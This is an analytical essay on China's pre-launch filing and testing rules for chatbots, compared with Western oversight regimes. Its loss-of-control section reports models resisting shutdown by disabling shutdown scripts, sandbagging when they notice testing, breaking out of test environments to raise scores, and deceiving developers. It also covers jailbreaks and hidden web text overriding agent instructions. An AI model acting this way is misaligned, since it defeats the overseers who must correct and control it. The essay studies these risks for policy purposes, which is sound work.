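Before a Chinese company can offer a general chatbot to the public, it must test the model, write up the results and wait for the cyberspace regulator to accept them. The company runs most of the tests itself. This arrangement is much better suited to catching common content faults, such as insults and banned political claims, than rare failures that could do great damage.

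### From the first form to launch

Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires a company to complete a security assessment and a filing if it builds a chatbot on a large model and the chatbot can influence public opinion.

The first form is the algorithm filing, which predates the rules on generative AI. The company describes its algorithm in the Cyberspace Administration's online system and attaches a self-assessment. Han Kun explains that, for synthetic content, the duty covers technical suppliers as well as the companies that run the service, so a developer can't leave the filing to its customers.

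The 2022 rules on algorithms formally give providers ten working days after launch to register, but Wang and colleagues say providers must register before they offer a service. Missing documents are the main obstacle to registration. The regulator has 30 working days to accept a complete application or to refuse an incomplete one with reasons. By August 2024 the registers held 2,579 entries, of which only 188 were generative AI services. Most of the rest were algorithms for synthetic media.

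The security self-assessment takes far more work. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, was the first detailed guide to it. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 was developed from this document and took effect on 1 November 2025.

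Under TC260-003, the company may carry out the assessment with its own staff or hire an outside assessor. It marks every provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence. If the company does its own assessment, the legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side must all sign, although the legal representative may sign in two of these roles. The regulator therefore knows whom to contact if the report turns out to be false.

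A company that doesn't meet a provision may still be able to file its model. It can show that a different measure works equally well, or explain how it plans to comply later, and the report then concludes that it meets the requirements "partially". TC260-003 doesn't specify whether that is enough for a filing. The 2025 standard has more detailed tests but omits the rules on signatures and overall conclusions.

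The company has to check its training data before it has a model to test. It must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks. After collection, it must sample the data again and filter everything it keeps. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

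The suggested checks on paperwork are stricter than those on content. An assessor samples at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself, and a single missing collection record makes the result non-compliant. The check for illegal content allows up to 160 violations in a sample of 4,000 items. The assessor also checks another 4,000 items for personal information, and each item that contains any needs the person's consent or another legal basis. This requirement would be extremely hard to meet for a model trained on billions of web pages if assessors read it literally.

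After testing the model's answers, the company sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office, along with supporting material such as its test questions and blocked keywords. The provincial office examines the application and passes it to the national office in Beijing. Officials can test the model again. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were testing companies' models with batches of questions. An employee of one Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company had failed on its first attempt and had to guess why, and that the whole process took months.

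Officials call this a filing, but the company can't safely launch until the regulator acts, which supports Angela Huyue Zhang's view of it as a licence. The milder name suits a ministry that lacks the power to create licences, but it is less helpful to the company. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review, and a long delay without a decision is harder to challenge in court than a written refusal.

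Once the service has its filing number, the company can launch it, but must display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product page. A business that only calls a filed model through an interface follows a shorter procedure and registers with the local office. TC260-003 required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed. The 2025 standard drops that requirement, but the shorter procedure is still open only to businesses using filed models, so a start-up building on an unfiled American model would have to go through the full procedure.

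According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications had registered locally. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction.

The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, notes that these totals count services, not models or companies. One company can file several services, and may have to file again when it extends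 one. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to add tablets and laptops to its Apple Intelligence service, according to a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The official list contains only completed filings. Without knowing how many applications failed or were abandoned, outsiders can't tell whether the review is a serious obstacle or mainly a delay.

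### What the pass marks allow

GB/T 45654-2025 sorts its 31 risks into five groups. Eight concern the core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as stolen trade secrets, and seven the rights of others. The last two, badly wrong answers and useless ones, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine.

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 and 20 for each of the others. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The company must update all three question banks at least once a month.

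| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Most failures that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items in each medium | 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
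| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

These figures are the same in both documents, but their status has changed. TC260 presented all of them as requirements in 2024. The 2025 standard, which CSET translated, includes only the 90 per cent mark in its main text and lists the table's other marks in an appendix of reference methods.

The pass mark permits 100 unsafe answers, or 10 per cent, but the questions are designed to provoke bad answers, so the rate in ordinary conversations would be much lower. The 90 per cent mark also applies to what the model writes before any filter changes or blocks it, not to the finished service, so users could see far fewer unsafe answers if the filters work well.

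The limit on refusals stops a company from passing simply by training its chatbot to refuse every question about Chinese politics, history or culture. The questions that the model should answer must include at least 20 on each of nine such subjects, among them China's political system, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs". That makes at least 180 of the minimum 500 questions, or 36 per cent. A model that refused them all would far exceed the 5 per cent limit, so the company has to teach it acceptable answers, which are probably more useful than refusals to a government that cares about public opinion.

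A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure a common fault fairly well. If 90 per cent of the sampled answers are acceptable, the usual formula for the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence gives:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The true share of acceptable answers to questions of this kind is therefore probably between about 88 and 92 per cent. A model that gives unsafe answers 11 per cent of the time should fail, but it would pass about one test in six by luck. If the company drew five independent samples and reported the best, the chance of a pass would rise to about 60 per cent. Having the regulator draw the sample would prevent this.

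A bigger problem is that the company writes the test questions itself. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require the company to keep the questions used for training separate from those used for testing. A model trained on the test questions can score 95 per cent and still handle other risky questions badly. Using questions that officials keep secret partly solves this, and the reported batch tests suggest that regulators know it.

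With a single pass mark, a model can also pass despite failing every question on one risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25. A model that got them all wrong would lose only about 2.5 percentage points. Officials would presumably object if they noticed, but the standard sets no separate pass mark for any risk.

The test is much worse at catching rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose that one risky question in 10,000 leads the model to give real help with a biological weapon. A sample of 1,000 risky questions would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1,000). If users asked a million risky questions, about 100 would still get the dangerous answer. If the test did find one, it would count as one of the 100 permitted failures, the same as a rude remark about somebody's age.

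Testing with more questions improves the estimate of a model's failure rate only slowly. If a model answers 1,000 questions without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 answers without a failure. Both figures assume that users ask questions like those in the bank, but a criminal will keep rewording a request until the model complies.

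TC260-003 advised companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to uses such as making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. The tests therefore concentrate on content, which is what the Interim Measures mainly regulate.

### Labels, faults and updates

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label what their services generate. The labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. On a picture, for example, the height of the visible text must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shorter side. App stores must check the labelling materials before they list an app, so a missing label can delay a launch even after the filing is complete.

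Social media platforms check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If they find none but detect other signs of AI, they mark the file as suspected AI-generated content. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible label on request, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The system should catch many careless users, but it does much less against a determined fraudster, who can strip the metadata or run an open-weight model at home.

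After launch, a provider must correct and report illegal output, but it has no fixed deadline for retraining the model. The April 2023 draft set a three-month limit, and Zhang notes that removing it spared companies a potentially enormous cost. Separate rules in force since November 2025 do set a deadline for reporting security incidents, and operators generally have to report the more serious ones within four hours.

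Under TC260-003, providers were also supposed to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their service. The 2025 standard lets each provider set and announce its own limit, and calls for monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service.

A company should repeat its internal assessment after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important". A developer that changes its model every few weeks has a strong reason to call most changes minor. This may be the weakest point in the procedure, because the model people use in December can differ a good deal from the one that passed in June.

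### Penalties and campaigns

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the new provision on AI, sets no fine of its own. Regulators can instead penalize a chatbot company through Article 21 of the Interim Measures, which refers violations to existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes contain no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

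The amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine under that route from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The new maximum applies when a network operator fails to deal with prohibited information and the consequences are especially serious. A responsible manager can be fined up to 1 million yuan. But the duty concerns information that users publish, so it applies more clearly to a chatbot's answer once somebody has posted that answer online.

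The amended law also refers officials to the general rules on lighter penalties, which help companies that quickly correct minor violations. For a large developer, even the maximum fine would be small compared with the cost of training a model. The EU can fine the provider of a large model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Chinese regulator's stronger threat is to take the service offline in a country that had more than 700 million generative AI users by June 2026, according to figures reported by ABC Color.

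Much Chinese enforcement comes in campaigns, in which officials concentrate on one problem for a few months. The Cyberspace Administration began one against the misuse of AI in April 2025. In June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and AI agents, and removed about 960,000 items of illegal content. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists another campaign in February 2026 against false information spread without AI labels.

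Individual penalties can be mild. In 2024, after an AI writing tool produced prohibited content, officials in Chongqing warned its operator and suspended the tool for 15 days. A penalty of this size is a nuisance for a small company but is unlikely to deter a large one.

Such cases fit Zhang's argument about leniency. She argues that Chinese agencies answer to the leadership and therefore regulate lightly when the leaders want growth. The changes to the Interim Measures signalled to the agencies that they did. For example, the draft had required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, while the final version required only suitable measures towards accuracy.

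Her account also explains why leniency can end suddenly. Regulators were lenient with internet companies for years, until the authorities halted Ant Group's share offering in November 2020. Banking, competition, data and education regulators then joined the crackdown, which cut the value of large Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. A company that has seen this may obey a weakly enforced rule because it can't predict when enforcement will change.

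Events since Zhang wrote in 2024 support her argument more for model developers than for online content. The number of filed services rose from about 300 at the end of 2024 to 1,245, so the filing procedure has not kept the industry small. Publicised penalties have mostly involved small apps and individual accounts. But over the same period the government made labelling mandatory, raised the maximum fines and ran repeated campaigns.

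She also predicts that officials will act decisively once an AI danger becomes obvious, but perhaps too late to contain it. A few years without a disaster can't show whether she is right. The testing standard gives some reason to share her concern, because it checks for faults that regulators already know about.

The full text of a standard can appear weeks after the standard is issued. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* criticises the standards body for frequent delays in publishing its texts. The authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, but the full text did not appear on the committee's website until 30 June. Companies still had four months before it took effect, but members of the drafting group, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, would have known its contents before their smaller competitors did.

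### Outside checks in Britain, Europe and the United States

Prior filing covers companies that would never volunteer for a test, which is a major advantage over the main Western alternatives. It also gives officials a list of services and the people responsible for them before anything goes wrong. But it delays every applicant, including those whose chatbots pose little danger, and the public can't follow the discussions between companies and the regulator.

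The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely mainly on agreements with developers. Their specialists sometimes test models before release and try to get them to help with hacking or biological weapons. They can follow up a weakness over many attempts and, if the developer agrees, examine a model with its safeguards switched off. This is a far better way to look for rare failures than drawing prepared questions at random. But a developer can decline testing, and neither body can block a release.

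The American centre can also test any model whose weights are available to download. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the test. Still, the test measured resistance to jailbreaks, which a Chinese filing can miss because GB/T 45654-2025 sets no separate pass mark for it.

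The EU leaves the first round of testing to developers, as China does, but its testing duties apply only to large models with systemic risk. The AI Office can then demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Because the office doesn't approve models in advance, a careful developer can launch sooner than in China, but Europeans may already be using a dangerous model when the office begins to examine it.

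Illinois has chosen annual audits. These let an auditor compare a company's promises with its records and see whether it fixed last year's faults, which a test before launch can't do. But developers replace models so often that an auditor may spend weeks on one that hardly anybody still uses. Audits of a company's procedures stay useful longer than audits of a particular model, though good procedures are only indirect evidence that a model is safe.

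When companies hire their own auditors, customers and regulators need to know who those auditors are and whether others have complained about their work. California's public registry of AI auditors makes this easier to find out, but it can't prove that an auditor is competent and doesn't by itself require developers to hire one. China has a similar problem, since TC260-003 allows outside assessors but contains no test of their independence.

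The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has less legal force than any of these state measures. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A voluntary agreement is quick to make and can include companies in states that have no AI law, but nobody can enforce this one in court. If a signatory dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome report, the main penalty would be bad publicity.

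Evaluators who work inside AI companies could see much more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to hosting outside evaluators at his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch a model during training and examine versions that the company never releases, which Chinese filing doesn't cover. They could also learn about a worrying result on the day it appeared, instead of reading a summary months later.

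The arrangement resembles bank supervision in the United States, where government examiners with legal powers work on site at the largest banks. An AI evaluator who depends on the company's invitation has no such powers and no public employer, and may hesitate to give bad news to the company staff they work beside. This access would be much more useful if the law guaranteed it and let the evaluator report directly to a regulator.

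China could improve its system without adopting any of these approaches whole. Provincial offices already receive applications before launch, so they could add secret test questions and a separate pass mark for each severe risk. They could also give specialists a few days to attack the most capable models. Having specialists attack all 1,245 services would waste a lot of effort on customer-service bots.

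## Guarding against catastrophic misuse and loss of control

The tests that Chinese chatbots must pass before release are poor at finding rare failures that could kill many people. Governments worry mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Catastrophic misuse means that a person uses a model to cause mass harm, for example by getting help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Chinese official texts have described both dangers in growing detail since 2024, but hardly any of them require developers to address either.

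### From a distant scenario to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed the risk that AI would make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It was more speculative about loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Including self-awareness is odd, because a program doesn't need it to copy itself.

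Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It added the possibility that an AI system's intelligence could suddenly "leap" before the system started to seek power, and a new governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary published on the Cyberspace Administration's website later linked this principle to threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer read the text as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

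TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies drafted it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The new version describes much of what earlier versions treated as a future possibility as having already happened. TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) has a box on industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, or deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. Other models broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people may lose the ability to foresee or direct where this leads.

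These descriptions are much more useful to a regulator than the 2024 scenario, because an official can check whether a model tampers with a shutdown script, while nobody knows how to check whether it has become self-aware. The box also matters for China's own testing system, because a good score on 1,000 prepared questions is weaker evidence than it looks if a model can recognise a test and behave differently.

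The framework is less helpful about who should prevent such incidents. It divides risks into inherent risks from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and derivative risks to society. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and attacks a company's server fits all three categories, because the breakout counts as an inherent risk, the autonomous attack as an application risk, and the escape from human control as a derivative risk. Separate guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users should reduce the confusion, but they are not legally binding.

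The same text calls innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point and goal of governance. It also urges research on shared international norms for catastrophic risk, which suggests its drafters don't think such norms exist yet.

### Which texts bind the makers of AI agents

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a database, but an agent can delete the database itself.

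On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. The law-firm commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* ("Risk prevention and compliance for AI agents under the new policy", 2026) classes it as a policy document, so the policy directs officials and creates no duty that a court could enforce against a company. Press accounts therefore overstate it when they say it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour.

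The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls for users to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. It also promotes rapid adoption. According to Anue's *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展* (2026), the policy lists 19 kinds of use and serves a national target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027. Officials can be judged against that target, but nobody has set a comparable one for limiting loss of control.

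A right to the final decision protects people only if the system is built to enforce it. *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* ("How to set approval points for high-risk actions by AI agents"), a practitioner's guide for companies, explains that a written instruction to "ask first" is not enough, because the agent may lose track of it during a long task or hidden text on a web page may override it. The guide therefore puts the control in the software that operates the tools. If an agent proposes a payment, the software holds it, shows it to a named person, releases it only if that person approves, and keeps a record either way. Some actions, such as deleting logs or raising its own access rights, should be off limits to the agent.

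The guide also warns against asking for approval too often, because people start to click "yes" without reading. This seriously limits human control of very capable agents. A finance manager can judge a 40,000-yuan payment in a minute, but an engineer who approves thousands of lines of code an hour is mostly trusting the agent.

Version 3.0 of the safety framework has an appendix with similar controls. A column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), compares them to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when retiring it. China has already issued a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, but GB/Z documents are technical guidance, with even less force than recommended standards.

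| Text | What it contains on loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–26) | Descriptions of the risk, with suggested precautions | None |
| AI ethics review measures (March 2026) | Review of whether a project is controllable and trustworthy | A review procedure for projects within their scope |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Detection, blocking and recovery; users keep the final decision | Directs officials |
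| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai (July 2026) | AI should "always remain under human control" | Political authority, no legal duty |
| Industry pact on agents (November 2026) | Monitoring and automatic cut-offs | Voluntary |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Mandatory once issued |

Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued the industry pact. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that they promised "circuit breakers" to cut off an agent that behaves abnormally. The agent must not be able to disable these circuit breakers, because some models have reportedly disabled their own shutdown scripts.

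The mandatory standard matters most. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China's Standardization Law forbids producing, selling, importing or providing products and services that fail a mandatory standard, so regulators could keep an unsafe agent off the market without waiting for an AI law. But an agent that a developer uses only to build its next model may not count as a product or service. If so, the standard would leave the same gap for internal use as the 2023 measures on generative AI.

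The ethics measures could help fill that gap, because ethics review can begin while a project is still at the research stage. China's general 2023 rules on ethics review already require outside experts to give a second opinion on highly autonomous decision systems that carry safety or health risks. But an internal ethics committee is a weak check on a company's most valuable project, and the committee's members need to understand what they are reviewing.

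Caixin reported that in November 2026 the planning commission promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. If officials mean this literally, it would include training and internal use. They have not said which bodies will write these standards or whether companies will have to follow them.

### How Chinese scholars argue about extreme risk

Chinese criminal law scholars were already debating uncontrolled AI in 2018. That year, Liu Xianquan of East China University of Political Science and Law published *人工智能时代刑事责任与刑罚体系的重构* ("Restructuring criminal responsibility and punishment for the AI age"), which distinguished robots that act within their programming from future robots that act on a will of their own. He thought the law could hold the second kind responsible, and proposed punishing them by deleting their data, changing their programs or destroying them.

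Liu Yanhong, another criminal law scholar, attacked this kind of work in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal studies", 2019). She accused colleagues of inventing false problems about machines that didn't exist while neglecting existing technology. Her criticism still applies to the idea of punishing a robot, since deletion deters nobody if the robot doesn't care. It applies less to the underlying concern that a company may need to delete or alter a dangerous system quickly, whether or not the system has a will. A duty to do so belongs in safety regulation, where no one has to decide whether a machine can be guilty.

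The strongest Chinese academic support for acting on extreme risk comes from scholars of public policy. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gao Qiqi, then at East China University of Political Science and Law, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published in *Science* in 2024. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Xue is more reassuring about present agents. Anue reports his view that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and build the trust needed for wide use. These positions are compatible, because governments can adopt rules that make today's office assistants easier to sell while holding emergency powers over much stronger systems.

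The lawyers drafting or debating China's AI law generally prefer light rules but usually treat extreme risk as an exception. Ding Xiaodong would let model developers regulate themselves unless national security or major public safety is at stake. The draft by Zhang Linghan's group would require providers of critical AI to have an emergency plan, which could include interrupting the system. This is closer to a duty to stop a system, but weaker than requiring providers to interrupt it when a specified danger appears.

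Zhi Zhenfeng's proposal to legislate field by field is weakest on this subject. A hospital regulator can write rules for AI that reads X-rays, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a general model that copies itself onto other computers. Waiting for experience before writing a general law is sensible when mistakes are small enough to learn from, but not when an event might leave no chance to correct the law afterwards.

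Chinese law already applies the precautionary principle outside AI, despite the official preference for "inclusive and prudent" regulation. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 lists risk prevention among its principles and sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval or file before they start. Chinese legislators could apply the same approach to a small class of AI experiments without applying it to every chatbot. Deciding which experiments belong in that class would be difficult because AI researchers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas biologists can name the dangerous viruses.

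Agents have also changed what lawyers mean by an AI risk. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in remarks reported by OhmyNews that digital systems used to record events in the physical world, but an agent's computations can now affect it. A legal system built around harmful text must adapt to that change, and so must legal scholarship.

### Grading a danger that has no case file

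Engineers have tried to measure these risks. Jia Kun and colleagues distinguish dangers inside a model from dangers in its use. Of 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, they attributed 255 to the model itself, including cases where it invented facts, and 268 to people who attacked or abused it. They recommend making the model more robust to address the first kind, and building defences around it to address the second. The distinction is useful because filters don't make a model more accurate, and training it better doesn't prevent theft of its parameters.

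They then scored each type of risk from 1 to 9 on five measures and combined the scores:

impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × users affected

probability = 0.4 × repeatability + 0.4 × ease of exploitation + 0.2 × ease of discovery

The method's worked example is an AI search engine that gave false information about medicines. Experts judged that 22 per cent of its answers could lead to serious harm or death. It scored 9 for damage and 9 for users affected, so its impact was 9, the maximum. Its probability score was 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2. Together, these impact and probability scores count as a high risk under the method.

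An engineered pandemic might kill millions, but it couldn't score above 9 for impact. The researchers know this, and they exclude catastrophic risks from their grades because such risks combine very low probability with extreme harm and deep uncertainty. They leave these risks to specialists as a matter beyond routine regulation. This is honest, but it means that one of the more careful Chinese grading methods doesn't cover the risks people disagree about most seriously.

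The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, starts from those excluded cases. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains large models itself. The framework covers how developers should identify severe risks, set thresholds, test models, reduce risks and assign responsibility within the organisation. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks. Developers can proceed with ordinary precautions if a model is below the yellow line. If it is between the yellow and red lines, they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. If it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or deployment until the risk has come down.

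The method classifies a model by its abilities, where the developer will deploy it, and who or what might cause harm. A model that can write attack code is less dangerous on an isolated computer than in an agent with internet access, and a restricted version for trained security staff poses a different level of risk from either.

The laboratory's first tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical risks.

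That last result looked out of date within a year. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Concordia AI presented its monitoring of 47 frontier models. According to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), Concordia AI reported that frontier models could now find software flaws by themselves, with a risk that they would launch attacks. It also warned that AI was shortening research cycles from years to days, leaving people much less time to review the results. Thresholds are therefore useful only if models are tested often enough to detect when they pass them.

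The framework is voluntary, and its thresholds have no force in Chinese law. Still, it shows that a Chinese laboratory could write rules on when to stop that are as definite as most Western ones. Regulators could include those rules in a standard.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it meets those duties by other means. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian text closely.

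| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Help with such weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | Largely the same as California |
| How much harm counts | The company defines levels of risk and explains which it accepts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Largely the same as California |
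| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| If the risk is too high | The company may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable | The company must do what its own published framework promises | Largely the same as California |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

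Of the three, only the EU code has a general rule against going ahead when the risk is unacceptable. The rule may require a company to delay a release, restrict access or withdraw a model. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's supervision, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether the office is willing to challenge a company's judgement about its own product.

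New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's agreement with the legislature removed that ban and brought the text closer to California's. Companies had objected that "unreasonable" was too vague to plan around, a fair complaint about a rule that could block a product worth billions. The replacement is flawed too, because a developer whose published framework promises very little can easily comply.

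California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Chinese law has no counterpart to this requirement. China's deadline for reporting the more serious network incidents, about four hours, is much shorter than California's, but it applies when networks, systems or data suffer harm. An agent that deceived its supervisors but was caught before causing such harm would probably not trigger it.

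Company frameworks give more detail about the thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, because theft or misbehaviour inside the company could do damage before release. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar dangers, along with harmful manipulation and models that resist human control.

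Competition weakens these promises. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but it has since dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that stops alone takes all the losses while less careful rivals carry on. This weakness in voluntary thresholds is the best reason for wanting a slowdown that includes everyone.

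### Whether to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that progress "should be slower". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) also reports warnings from two Anthropic researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, said that developers seriously believed AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years above 10 per cent.

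Asked about such remarks, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun agreed that countries must prevent AI from "getting out of control" but did not endorse a slowdown. He said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. According to a headline in The Straits Times, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic.

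The best argument for slowing AI development is that safety research needs more time and some failures could be irreversible. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but after a sufficiently bad loss of control they could have no chance to correct their mistakes. Safety researchers need months to understand a model, while developers replace it within weeks, and this gap widens if AI speeds up the development of its successors. Models that behave well only during tests make the problem worse, because researchers then need new methods as well as more time. A delay is also useful if the probability of disaster is uncertain, since researchers would resolve some of that uncertainty during it.

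As a rough estimate, if a year's delay lowered the chance of everybody dying from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation (1 per cent of 8 billion). About 60 million people die every year, so if a year of faster AI progress would eventually have prevented a tenth of one year's deaths, the delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has shown that a year's delay would lower the risk by even one percentage point. If it lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, it would save 4 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 6 million lost.

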